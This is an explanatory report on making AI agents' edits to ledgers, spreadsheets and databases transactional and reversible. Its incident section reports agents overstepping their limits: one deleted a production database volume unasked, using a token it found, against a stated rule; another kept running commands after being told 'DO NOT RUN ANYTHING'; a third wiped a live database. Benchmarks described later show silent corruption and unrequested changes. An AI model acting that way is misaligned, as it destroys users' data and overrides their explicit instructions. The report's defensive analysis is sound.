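# Transactions, rollback and invariant checks for AI agents that edit files, spreadsheets and databases

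## What would it mean for an agent's edit to be a transaction?

In computing, a transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. Databases have offered transactions since the 1970s, which is why a power cut during a bank transfer does not make the money disappear. AI agents now make similar multi-step changes to ledgers, spreadsheets, source code and live services, usually without that protection.

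An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is one request to a program or service, such as writing a file, running a query or sending a message. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of several agents working on shared systems, describes tool calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything outside that context. Any protection for an artifact (a lasting object that people rely on, such as a workbook or a database) therefore has to operate at the tool call or in the systems behind it.

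### Why a change is final when the call returns

When an agent's edits can't be rolled back together, it is mostly because nobody set that up. A tool that writes a file replaces the old contents, which are lost unless some other program kept a copy. A tool that runs a database statement gets, by default, a transaction containing only that statement. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the result becomes final as soon as the statement succeeds. The manual page *BEGIN* (2025) calls this "autocommit" mode. An agent that sends five updates in five such calls has run five transactions, so if the fifth fails, a rollback can't undo the first four.

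Orchestrators, the programs that run an agent's loop, add little to this. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), who built a transaction layer for tool calls, report in *Atomix* that common orchestrators treat a tool's effect as settled when the tool returns.

A tool call's response is also less reliable than it looks. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) models a tool call as the action, the response, and the state of the world before and after. Earlier work on tool use assumed that the response accurately described the state after the call, but it may not. A call can change a ledger and then time out before the response arrives, and an agent that sees only the error may well try again. Whether the second attempt does harm depends on the type of change. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a "blind write", which sets a value regardless of what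 was there, from a "read-modify-write", which builds on the earlier value. Repeating a call that sets a balance to 6,800 is harmless, but repeating one that subtracts 1,200 deducts the amount twice.

### The ledger example

Suppose somebody has booked a laptop under the wrong heading, and an agent gets the job of moving the expense, 1,200 euros, from Travel to Equipment. It must correct the ledger, which is a database table. It must update a spreadsheet report that draws on the ledger, and it must e-mail the budget holder. The ledger keeps one running balance per category, so the correction takes two updates and the whole job takes four steps. (A ledger that stored a category on each expense would need only one update, and the first gap below would not arise. Good table design removes some of these problems before any agent comes near them.)

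| The agent stops after | Travel in the ledger | Equipment in the ledger | Travel and Equipment in the report | Budget holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading the instruction | 8,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 and 5,000 | not told |
| subtracting from Travel | 6,800 | 5,000 | 8,000 and 5,000 | not told |
| adding to Equipment | 6,800 | 6,200 | 8,000 and 5,000 | not told |
| updating the report | 6,800 | 6,200 | 6,800 and 6,200 | not told |
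| sending the e-mail | 6,800 | 6,200 | 6,800 and 6,200 | told |

If the agent stops after the first update, the two balances add up to 11,800 euros instead of 13,000, so 1,200 euros are missing. If it stops after the second, the ledger is right but the report is wrong, and nothing in the report shows the error. If it stops after the third step, every figure is right but the budget holder is still planning with the old ones. A dropped connection, a locked workbook or a user pressing cancel is enough to stop an agent.

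The order of steps also matters. If the agent sent the e-mail first and then failed, it would have announced a correction that never happened, and repairing the ledger or the workbook would not unsend the e-mail.

### Atomicity, consistency, isolation, durability

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where parties negotiate and then a signature binds them all at once. He gave transactions the properties of atomicity, consistency and durability. Two years later, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, Haerder and Reuter added isolation and coined the acronym ACID.

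Atomicity means that all the operations happen or none do. Haerder and Reuter add that the user must always know which of the two occurred, a condition people tend to forget. In the example, atomicity rules out the ledger that adds up to 11,800.

Isolation hides a transaction's changes from everyone else until it is complete. Without it, a colleague who totals the ledger between the agent's two updates gets 11,800. The ledger is correct again a second later, when the agent finishes, but the colleague may still paste the wrong figure into a budget request. Haerder and Reuter argue for isolation on the grounds that once other people have seen provisional data and acted on it, a transaction cannot return to its starting point without undoing their work too.

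Durability means that a completed change survives a crash. PostgreSQL's tutorial page *Transactions* gives the example of a customer who withdraws cash. The debit must not disappear in a crash just after he walks out the door. In the ledger job, the e-mail corresponds to the cash. By the time the budget holder reads that the correction is done, no crash should be able to reverse it.

Consistency means that a transaction takes the data from one legal state to another. If the database had a rule that a move between categories must leave the total at 13,000, it would reject a transaction in which an agent subtracted 1,200 from Travel and added 12,000 to Equipment.

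A database can provide all four for the two ledger updates. The tool, or the agent through the tool, sends BEGIN before them and COMMIT after them. But the database controls only its own tables. The workbook is a file stored elsewhere and a mail server handles the e-mail, so an agent can use database transactions perfectly and still leave a stale report or an uninformed budget holder.

### The write-ahead log, commit, abort and savepoint

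Databases get most of this from one device, the write-ahead log. Gray, McJones and colleagues, in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, described it in 1981 for System R, an experimental IBM database. Applied to the ledger, it works like this:

1. For each update the database writes a log record with the transaction's identifier, the row, the old value (8,000) and the new value (6,800).
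2. It puts that record on disk before the changed row replaces the old one there. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* gives the same rule for a present-day system.
3. When the program asks to commit, the database adds a commit record and forces all of the transaction's log records to disk, with the commit record last.
4. The transaction commits at the instant when that last record reaches the disk. After a crash, the database reads the log, redoes the transactions that have a commit record and undoes those that lack one.

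Making many changes behave as one thus comes down to a single write, which is either on the disk or missing.

To abort, the database reads the transaction's log backward and restores each old value, so Equipment returns to 5,000 and then Travel to 8,000. The program can request an abort, or the database can force one, for instance when two transactions are each waiting for the other. In Gray and colleagues' experience, about 97 percent of transactions succeeded, and almost all the others failed because of incorrect input or because a user cancelled, not because of a crash. Gray points out that a program can also abort when the data "looks bad", which requires nothing extra because the database can already undo changes. For agents, this is probably more valuable than crash recovery, since their mistakes are a bigger worry than power cuts.

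PostgreSQL's *SAVEPOINT* defines a savepoint as a mark inside an open transaction to which the program can return. An agent could subtract 1,200 from Travel, set a savepoint, add the money to Furniture by mistake, roll back to the savepoint, add it to Equipment and then commit. Nobody else would see the entry under Furniture. Gray and colleagues illustrate savepoints with an airline clerk who books a journey of several flights and sets one before and after each exchange with the system, so that the clerk loses only the latest step if a flight is unavailable. An agent's job looks much more like that series of exchanges than like a bank transfer. However, savepoints last only as long as the open transaction, and a restart can erase them.

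A transaction can't be rolled back once it has committed. If the agent commits the wrong amount, durability means that the wrong amount persists. Haerder and Reuter treat every committed transaction as correct by definition, so the only remedy for faulty data is a countertransaction, which Gray had already called a compensating transaction. The general term for offsetting an old action with a new one is compensation.

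### Consistency is only as good as the declared rules

Gray defines consistency in terms of assertions about the data, which he calls "system consistency constraints". PostgreSQL's *Glossary* defines it in terms of integrity constraints. A transaction may violate some of them while it runs, but the database rolls it back if any are still violated when it commits. Both definitions depend on rules that a person has written down. If nobody declared that the total must stay the same, an agent can subtract 1,200 from Travel and commit, and the transaction still satisfies all four ACID properties.

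A PostgreSQL check constraint can refer only to values in a single row, so it can forbid a negative balance but cannot check that all categories add up to 13,000. That check requires a trigger, a function that the database runs inside the same transaction and whose failure makes the statement fail. The trigger would have to wait until commit, because the total is expected to be wrong between the two updates. It would still accept an edit that moved the 1,200 euros to Furniture, or that moved a different expense of the same amount, because the total is right in both cases.

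The word "consistency" has confused specialists. In 1981, Gray and colleagues used "consistent" to mean that transactions appear to run one at a time, which is now called isolation. Apple's documentation for its FoundationDB database warns of another sense, from a theorem about distributed systems, in which consistency concerns when one client's writes become visible to others. Helland, who has spent most of his career building transaction systems, admits in his 2021 article *ACID* that for 37 years he thought the C did little more than restate isolation. Reuter then told him it had meant that the application decides when the set of changes is complete.

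An agent decides which changes belong in a transaction while it is running, whereas the programmer of a payroll program decides this long beforehand, and other people have the chance to test it. If the agent forgets the spreadsheet and commits only the ledger, it has declared an incomplete job complete, and the database has no rule for rejecting it.

### How agents differ from ordinary transaction programs

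Gray thought transactions worked very well for airline reservations, electronic funds transfer and car rental, and he noted that these all use simple, short transactions. Haerder and Reuter also describe the typical transaction as a short sequence of interactions with the database. Agents differ from that pattern in several ways.

An agent's steps are not known in advance. In the standard funds-transfer program, which both 1981 and 1983 texts print in full, the debit, the credit and the entry in a history file are all written out before the program runs. An agent that opens the report may find a second sheet that repeats the Travel figure, which adds a step that nobody listed. Planning around declared steps was hard even with fixed programs. Gray recounts that IBM's IMS database once avoided conflicts by having each transaction declare in advance what it would touch, and that it abandoned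 the scheme in 1973. Locking each item at the moment of use proved simpler, but agents strain that method too because they read so widely. Lyu and colleagues describe them searching entire code repositories to find one thing.

Somebody also has to choose where the transaction begins and ends. Mohammadi and colleagues leave this choice to the people who connect the agent to its tools, and recommend the smallest piece of the agent's intent whose effects must settle together. That is usually more than one call but less than a whole workflow. For the expense correction, it is all four steps. A database redoes a transaction by replaying recorded values, but an agent that starts again from the same instruction may take different steps. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, allow this variation and set requirements only for the committed outcome.

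Agents also pause between reading and writing. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for groups of agents, puts database transactions at microseconds and a language model's inference at seconds to minutes. Lyu and colleagues start from milliseconds for the database, but inference is still much slower. During the pause, the value the agent read stays unchanged in its context. Suppose the agent reads a Travel balance of 8,000 and works for forty seconds, during which a colleague books a train ticket for 300 euros. The balance is now 8,300, but the agent subtracts 1,200 from the figure it remembers and writes 6,800, which leaves out the ticket. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) locates the danger in this interval, when the data the agent has read is neither locked nor easy to check again.

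Locking the ledger for the whole forty seconds would increase the risk of deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other forever. Gray noted that deadlocks appeared to rise with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. They were so rare in the systems of 1981 that he wrote that they "seem to be miracles". Lyu and colleagues ran agents under conventional locking on ten workloads and counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial. They had picked workloads in which the agents compete for the same state, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, but it does show how far agents are from the conditions under which locking rarely caused deadlocks.

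The remaining difference is that agents change storage that a system can restore and also cause external effects, meaning consequences outside that storage. Gray sorted actions into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, do not need to be undone. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can be undone and redone. Real actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. Gray compares a log to the string Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth, which let him undo his entry but not the killing of the Minotaur. In the expense job, the agent's notes are unprotected, the ledger rows are protected and the e-mail is real. The workbook is harder to classify because its earlier contents can be recovered only if something recorded them.

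Ordinary programs also send e-mails and dispense cash, and Gray's rule was to delay such real actions until commit. This works only if the program can continue without the result, which an agent often cannot do. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent repairing a live server cluster, which has to apply a new configuration before it can see whether the fault is gone. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a holiday booking that combines a refundable flight, a hotel with a cancellation fee and a confirmation e-mail that nobody can unsend. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would bring back its memory but would not undo the bookings or the e-mail. Gray used a similar example, a travel agent booking flights, cars and rooms, to show where his concept of a transaction "crumbles".

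### A looser kind of transaction

Recent proposals therefore weaken the definition. Sun and colleagues propose that an agent's effects become visible only after every required operation and check has succeeded. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever is recoverable. They also extend consistency to include agreement with the user's goal and the available evidence, which they test using execution errors, the model's confidence in its output and its reflection on its work. These signals may well catch mistakes that no declared rule covers, but they are estimates. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6 percent improvement over other agents in benchmark performance, which does not measure how often a bad state gets past the checks.

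In *Cordon* (2026), the system has a preparation phase in which it records reversible changes and holds back external effects. If the whole transaction then passes a validity check, the system keeps the changes and releases the approved effects, which it no longer treats as recoverable.

Under this plan, the two ledger updates and the new report would stay provisional, the e-mail would wait in a queue, and one check would cover all of them. A small gap would remain, because committing the ledger, replacing the workbook and sending the e-mail are still separate events on separate systems. Mohammadi and colleagues regard simultaneous release across such systems as impossible for any layer that sits above the tools. A crash between these events could still leave a corrected ledger and an e-mail in the queue.

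## How do agents damage real artifacts, and how often?

The agent in the ledger example leaves, at worst, a wrong total or an out-of-date report. Real agents have done more harm. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported agents that deleted whole databases and project folders, sometimes during an unrelated job. The owner of a deleted database usually finds out within minutes, but silent corruption can take far longer to find. Silent corruption is damage to an artifact's content that raises no error or warning, such as two swapped digits in an old invoice or a condition missing from a contract.

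Most evidence on deletions comes from the people who lost data and the companies involved. Researchers have measured silent corruption with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

### Deletions in live systems

The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's side, written a day later, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database, and was written after the data had been recovered.

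The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in the company's test environment, a separate copy of the service, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password that one program uses with another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request with that token deleted the volume that held the production database in nine seconds, by Crane's count.

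Railway's API, which lets other programs give it instructions, required no confirmation and had no undo. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well.

The two accounts conflict over the token and the backups. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing warned him that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, tied to one workspace or one project, but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens steered people toward more access than they needed. Crane's complaint seems partly fair, because apart from a sign-in system for third-party apps, none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists restricts its holder to one kind of operation.

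Crane found that the backups were gone along with the volume, and he quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS went back to the newest copy he could restore, which was three months old. He spent that Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while renters were arriving to collect their cars. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the customer got all of its data back. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says the recovery came two days after the deletion. The accounts are consistent if Crane was describing the backups that a customer can see and Abdelwahab the ones that only Railway's staff can reach. In that case, PocketOS's data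 was recovered from a copy that its agent could not reach.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It listed the instructions it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the session. It is better evidence that the agent's instructions included the prohibition and that it deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

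Three months later another agent destroyed a live database, this time with a command for comparing database structures. The only evidence is one developer's Reddit post, retold in Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. They had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and allowed it to read the code repository, run commands and repair problems in the database's structure and content.

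One of those commands came from Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma does its comparison with a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from a stored list of past changes. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database, as designed, and began to rebuild it from an outdated list.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries, and two tables disappeared because the old list did not contain them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered most of the lost data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

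A filter that searches an agent's commands for words such as "delete" or "drop" would probably have missed this command, because the destructive step happened inside Prisma and the harm depended on which address the agent supplied. Antipov advises requiring confirmation for every Prisma migration command and giving agents read-only access by default. The agent at PocketOS also mistook live data for something disposable, and in both cases the agent had access it didn't need for the job.

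Other reports have less evidence behind them. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project folder in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the claim on 25 September. Because the source is one person's missing post, the claim is little more than an allegation.

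Crane, an angry customer of Cursor, also gives a second-hand account of a case from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The deleted files were under version control, so the user could probably restore the last committed versions, but not any work done since.

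### A deletion that may not involve an agent

In October 2026, a story spread that an agent had erased an entire Swedish season of *The Challenge*. According to unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose claim is summarised in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the agent had deleted the project beyond recovery, along with hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

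Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error, with no AI involved. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* noted that nobody had reported what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server.

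TV4's denial is not conclusive, because the company has a reputation to protect, but it rests on an investigation, while the claim comes from anonymous sources. The case does not belong in a count of agent incidents unless better evidence turns up. It is still relevant to backups, because a working backup would have prevented the loss of the season, no matter who deleted the edit.

We can't calculate from these incidents how often agents delete data. That would also require the number of sessions in which agents had similar access and destroyed nothing, and people don't usually post about those sessions. The reports show only that deletions happen, roughly how they happen, and that they have happened with models that were among the strongest on sale at the time.

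### Measuring silent corruption with round trips

To check whether a model has quietly damaged a document, a tester needs to know the correct result. Writing correct results by hand takes a lot of work, particularly for long documents in specialised fields. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this work by asking a model to make an edit and then reverse it, so the correct final result is the original document. Microsoft Research published the benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026.

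One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one per expense category. In a new session, with no access to the original, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in order of date. If the model works perfectly, the ledger comes back as it was. Suppose a ledger of four entries comes back like this:

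| Date | Entry | Original amount | Amount after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Train ticket | 300 | 300 |
| 5 March | Laptop | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 9 March | Hotel | 450 | 540 |
| 12 March | Monitor | 280 | (entry missing) |

The hotel amount is corrupted and the monitor is gone. The tester can confirm both without writing out the correct category files. The model raised no error in either session.

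A program then scores how similar the returned version is to the original. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field, because ordinary measures of text similarity give little weight to a changed digit. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps count 40 percent each and the tips 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. Laban and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge similarity, but found that it missed many of the finer differences.

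The method misses some failures. If the model files the hotel entry under Equipment when it splits the ledger, the merge can put it back in date order, and the score will be perfect. A model that ignored both instructions would also get a perfect score, although Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting the edits.

DELEGATE-52 contains 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and crystallography to music notation and textile patterns. Each environment has a real document of a few thousand tokens (several pages), five to ten reversible edits, and a larger set of related files irrelevant to the edits. In the main experiment, each of 19 models went through ten round trips in a row (20 interactions). The models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full.

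The table gives the average scores of the three strongest models and of GPT 4o, an older model. Its last column shows how many runs had at least one critical failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of ten points or more in a single round trip.

| Model (tested spring 2026) | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by interaction 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
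| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Roughly 80 percent of the damage came from critical failures, in which a model ruined a substantial part of the document at once, rather than from gradual wear. Gemini 3.1 Pro got through all 20 interactions without a critical failure in about six runs out of ten. Checking only an agent's first few edits can therefore miss serious damage later in the run.

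The kind of damage changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a count of lines or entries can reveal. With the strongest models, most of the loss comes from content that is still there but wrong, like the hotel at 540.

Results also vary greatly by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98 percent of the content after 20 interactions. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this threshold, and it was the only field in which most models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on recipes, fiction and earnings statements. An agent's good results on code are therefore poor evidence of how it will treat a financial report.

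### What makes the damage worse

Laban and colleagues varied several conditions with a smaller group of models. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on documents of about 10,000. After only two interactions, the scores were 97.3 and 90.1 percent, so a short trial would have missed most of the difference. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent. When the runs were extended to 100 interactions, its score fell below 60 percent. The losses slowed but showed no sign of levelling off.

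Models also did worse at splitting, merging or classifying the contents of a whole document than at changing a piece of text in one place. Summarizing a year of expenses by category is therefore riskier than correcting a single expense.

In the experiment closest to the agents in this report, all four models did worse, by about six points on average, when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. This is surprising, because tools let a model replace a single line, whereas a model without them has to rewrite the whole document and can make a mistake anywhere in it.

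This is partly because the models seldom used the tools in ways that would have protected the document. GPT 4.1 edited by running code about 10 percent of the time and GPT 5.4 about 45 percent. Otherwise, they mostly wrote out the files themselves, as they would have without tools. The tools also added text to the context, with each task taking around 8 to 12 tool calls and two to five times as much input. Laban and colleagues chose tasks that a short program cannot complete alone, so the result probably understates how much tools help with jobs such as sorting a spreadsheet.

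### How far the round-trip results carry over to ordinary work

The study attracted enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The clarification describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long chains of edits with little human checking. The scores measure how much content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The tool setup was simplified and does not represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage through checking steps, specialised tools and human oversight. Microsoft also warns against reading the results as evidence that AI has no practical value at work.

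Most of this is reasonable. Few people have a document restructured 20 times without opening it. But critical failures also occurred in the first round trip, which is just two edits. They appeared in about one in fifteen runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about one in seven with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Microsoft also gives no figure for how much the checking steps in commercial products help.

The age of these results is a bigger reason for caution. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, the model in the July database incident, and OpenAI has moved to its GPT-6 generation. Newer models very likely score higher, so the percentages describe models as of spring 2026. The pattern of rare, large failures may last longer, because Laban and colleagues found it in both strong and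 weak models.

### Correct cells in incorrect workbooks

A round trip ends where it started, so it cannot show whether an agent would have completed useful work. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested that with 321 tasks on business workbooks, most of them financial. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells. Finance experts prepared a correct version of each workbook, and two further experts solved each task independently to confirm that it had only one right answer.

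Zhu and colleagues tested eight models as agents that could run commands, inspect the workbook and submit the result, with up to 50 turns each. For everything except charts, they compared the result with the experts' version in two ways. The cell score is the share of target cells (those the task requires the agent to change) that have the right value. The workbook score is stricter, because a workbook counts as correct only if every cell matches, including those the agent should have left alone.

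Claude Opus 4.6 did best:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Target cells correct | Whole workbooks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Building a financial model | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making charts | 24 | (not scored) | 62.5%, from a list of criteria |
| All tasks | 321 | 77.2% | 34.89% |

The two totals cover slightly different tasks because only the second includes charts. Without the charts, the percentages work out to 97 correct workbooks out of 297, or 32.7 percent.

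The gap between 77.2 and 34.89 percent includes both unfinished work and collateral changes, meaning changes to things that the task did not involve, so it does not measure damage alone. An agent fails the task if it gets 593 of 594 target cells right and leaves the last one blank, or if it gets all 594 right but overwrites a cell on another sheet. Both failures count the same in the workbook score, though an accountant would find the blank cell much sooner than the overwritten one.

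Part of the gap is also plain arithmetic. If an agent got each cell right with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of the others, it would complete 594 cells without a mistake only 55 percent of the time. (Real errors come in clusters, because one bad formula can spoil a whole column, so this illustrates how strict the score is and does not predict it.)

Collateral changes appear to be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Code sort the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.6 by cause. Most often, the agent had not inspected the workbook thoroughly enough or had chosen the wrong cells to change. An agent that writes into the wrong cell has usually damaged something else as well as failed to make the intended edit. In one case, the agent had to fill gaps in a bank's financial model. It used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them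 at rows that did not match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1 percent of the target cells came out right.

The agent did worst on tasks that asked it to find and repair errors. The instructions did not give the location or type of the errors, as is usual when someone inherits a workbook and suspects that something is wrong with it. The agent failed to produce the right value in half of the target cells, and it fully repaired the workbook about one time in eight.

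Zhu and colleagues also tested four commercial spreadsheet assistants on 30 difficult tasks, which is relevant to Microsoft's point about specialised products. None did better than the general models in the researchers' own setup, and the best, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4 percent. Thirty tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results are no evidence that commercial assistants had solved the problem by June 2026.

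The software around a model seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues ran GLM-5 in four setups on 50 tasks, cell scores differed by at most about four points, but workbook scores ranged from 8.66 percent in two general coding tools to 15.45 percent in the team's own setup. That gap is only three or four tasks, so it is weak evidence at most.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preserved documents best in DELEGATE-52, came third here with 23.68 percent. The tasks and tools differ too much for a strict comparison, but leaving content intact and completing a job may well be separate skills.

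### Changes that nobody requested

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduces OfficeEditBench, a benchmark for edits to spreadsheets, presentations and text documents that checks for unfinished work and collateral changes separately. Each of its 170 tasks comes with an edit contract, a machine-checked statement of what the edit may change and what it must preserve. The preservation requirement is a frame condition, which means that everything outside the requested change has to stay as it was.

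In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved records add up to 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in a slide presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure, without changing the raw records or the data for other months and states. Fixing only the workbook would leave the slides wrong, and changing the raw records would alter the evidence.

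Before using their checks on agents, Wu and Wu tested them on prepared files. For each of the 50 easy tasks, they added one unrelated change to the correct answer. The checker rejected all 50 files, but the same files averaged 90 out of 100 on the partial score. A benchmark that reports only an average can therefore make files with unauthorised changes look nearly perfect.

Three commercial agents, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, then did all the tasks. Wu and Wu froze the results on 26 September 2026, so they are several months newer than the DELEGATE-52 scores. At least some of the Codex runs used a GPT-6 model. The table shows how many results met the complete contract.

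| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one small edit in one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The zeros are hard to interpret. The hard tasks involve spreadsheets with 160,000 rows or more, over 100 slides and documents of around 90 pages. The agents delivered a complete set of valid files in 145 of the 150 attempts, but none of those sets contained all of the required updates, so collateral changes cannot be the only cause of the zeros. The check on document text outside the target failed in 34 of WorkBuddy's 46 complete sets, 45 of Doubao's 50 and all 49 of Codex's. The check itself may be unreliable, since it failed every set that Codex delivered. Wu and Wu also note that these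 counts do not show how many passages changed or whether the changes mattered.

The medium tasks give a cleaner measure. WorkBuddy made every required update in 45 of them, but 8 of those 45 results (about 18 percent) still failed because something protected had changed. Codex made every required update in 49, and 5 of those (about 10 percent) failed for the same reason. Wu and Wu did not have comparable figures for Doubao. These rates are among the most direct estimates of collateral change in recent products, but the samples are small and the counts include changes in format and structure as well as content.

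On the easy tasks, Codex got every requested edit right, and all eight of its failures were spreadsheets in which a hidden sheet had become visible. Many users would not mind this, but it would be a serious leak for someone who had hidden a list of salaries before sending the file to a client.

The automatic checker also makes mistakes. It rejected a chart in which Codex had entered the exact approved figure for California, because the reference answer was rounded and differed by 23 megawatt-hours. It also rejected a note that correctly excluded cancelled flights but lacked the expected phrase. Neither result is among Codex's five. No independent reviewers have confirmed the verdicts. The three products worked under different conditions, and some results come from repeated attempts, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them.

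In one workbook from WorkBuddy, the figures were right but no longer updated when the source data changed. The tester attributed this to the agent replacing an averaging formula with a fixed number. In a flight report, the agent changed the rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counts as late, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay listed as on time. In a third file, it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but also dropped the condition that the supplier must first submit a valid invoice. A user who checked only the deadline might not notice the missing condition.

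## How can files, spreadsheets and databases be returned to an earlier state?

Rollback works only if something recorded the earlier state before the agent changed it. A full copy is the most obvious record, but copying a large database before every job takes minutes and a lot of disk space. Most of the methods below leave the old data in place and store only the changes.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The record of the earlier state must be complete, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. The first two conditions depend on how people set up their storage, but a backup can't help with the third.

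### Files

Git, the version control program that most software developers use, saves snapshots, called commits, of the files that the user has told it to track. If somebody commits before the agent starts, one command restores those files. Git can also give the agent a separate working tree, a second folder attached to the same repository, so half-finished edits stay out of the folder where a colleague is working. *EvoGit* (2025), a system in which several agents develop a program together, makes a commit for every edit.

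If an agent deletes a file that nobody added to Git, though, such as an installed package or a local settings file, Git has no copy to restore. Git's undo commands can also fail to restore part of Git's own state. Waghmare and Sufi tested a "soft reset", which takes back the latest commit but keeps the edited files. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the files looked right after the reset, but the reset did not restore Git's record that a merge was pending.

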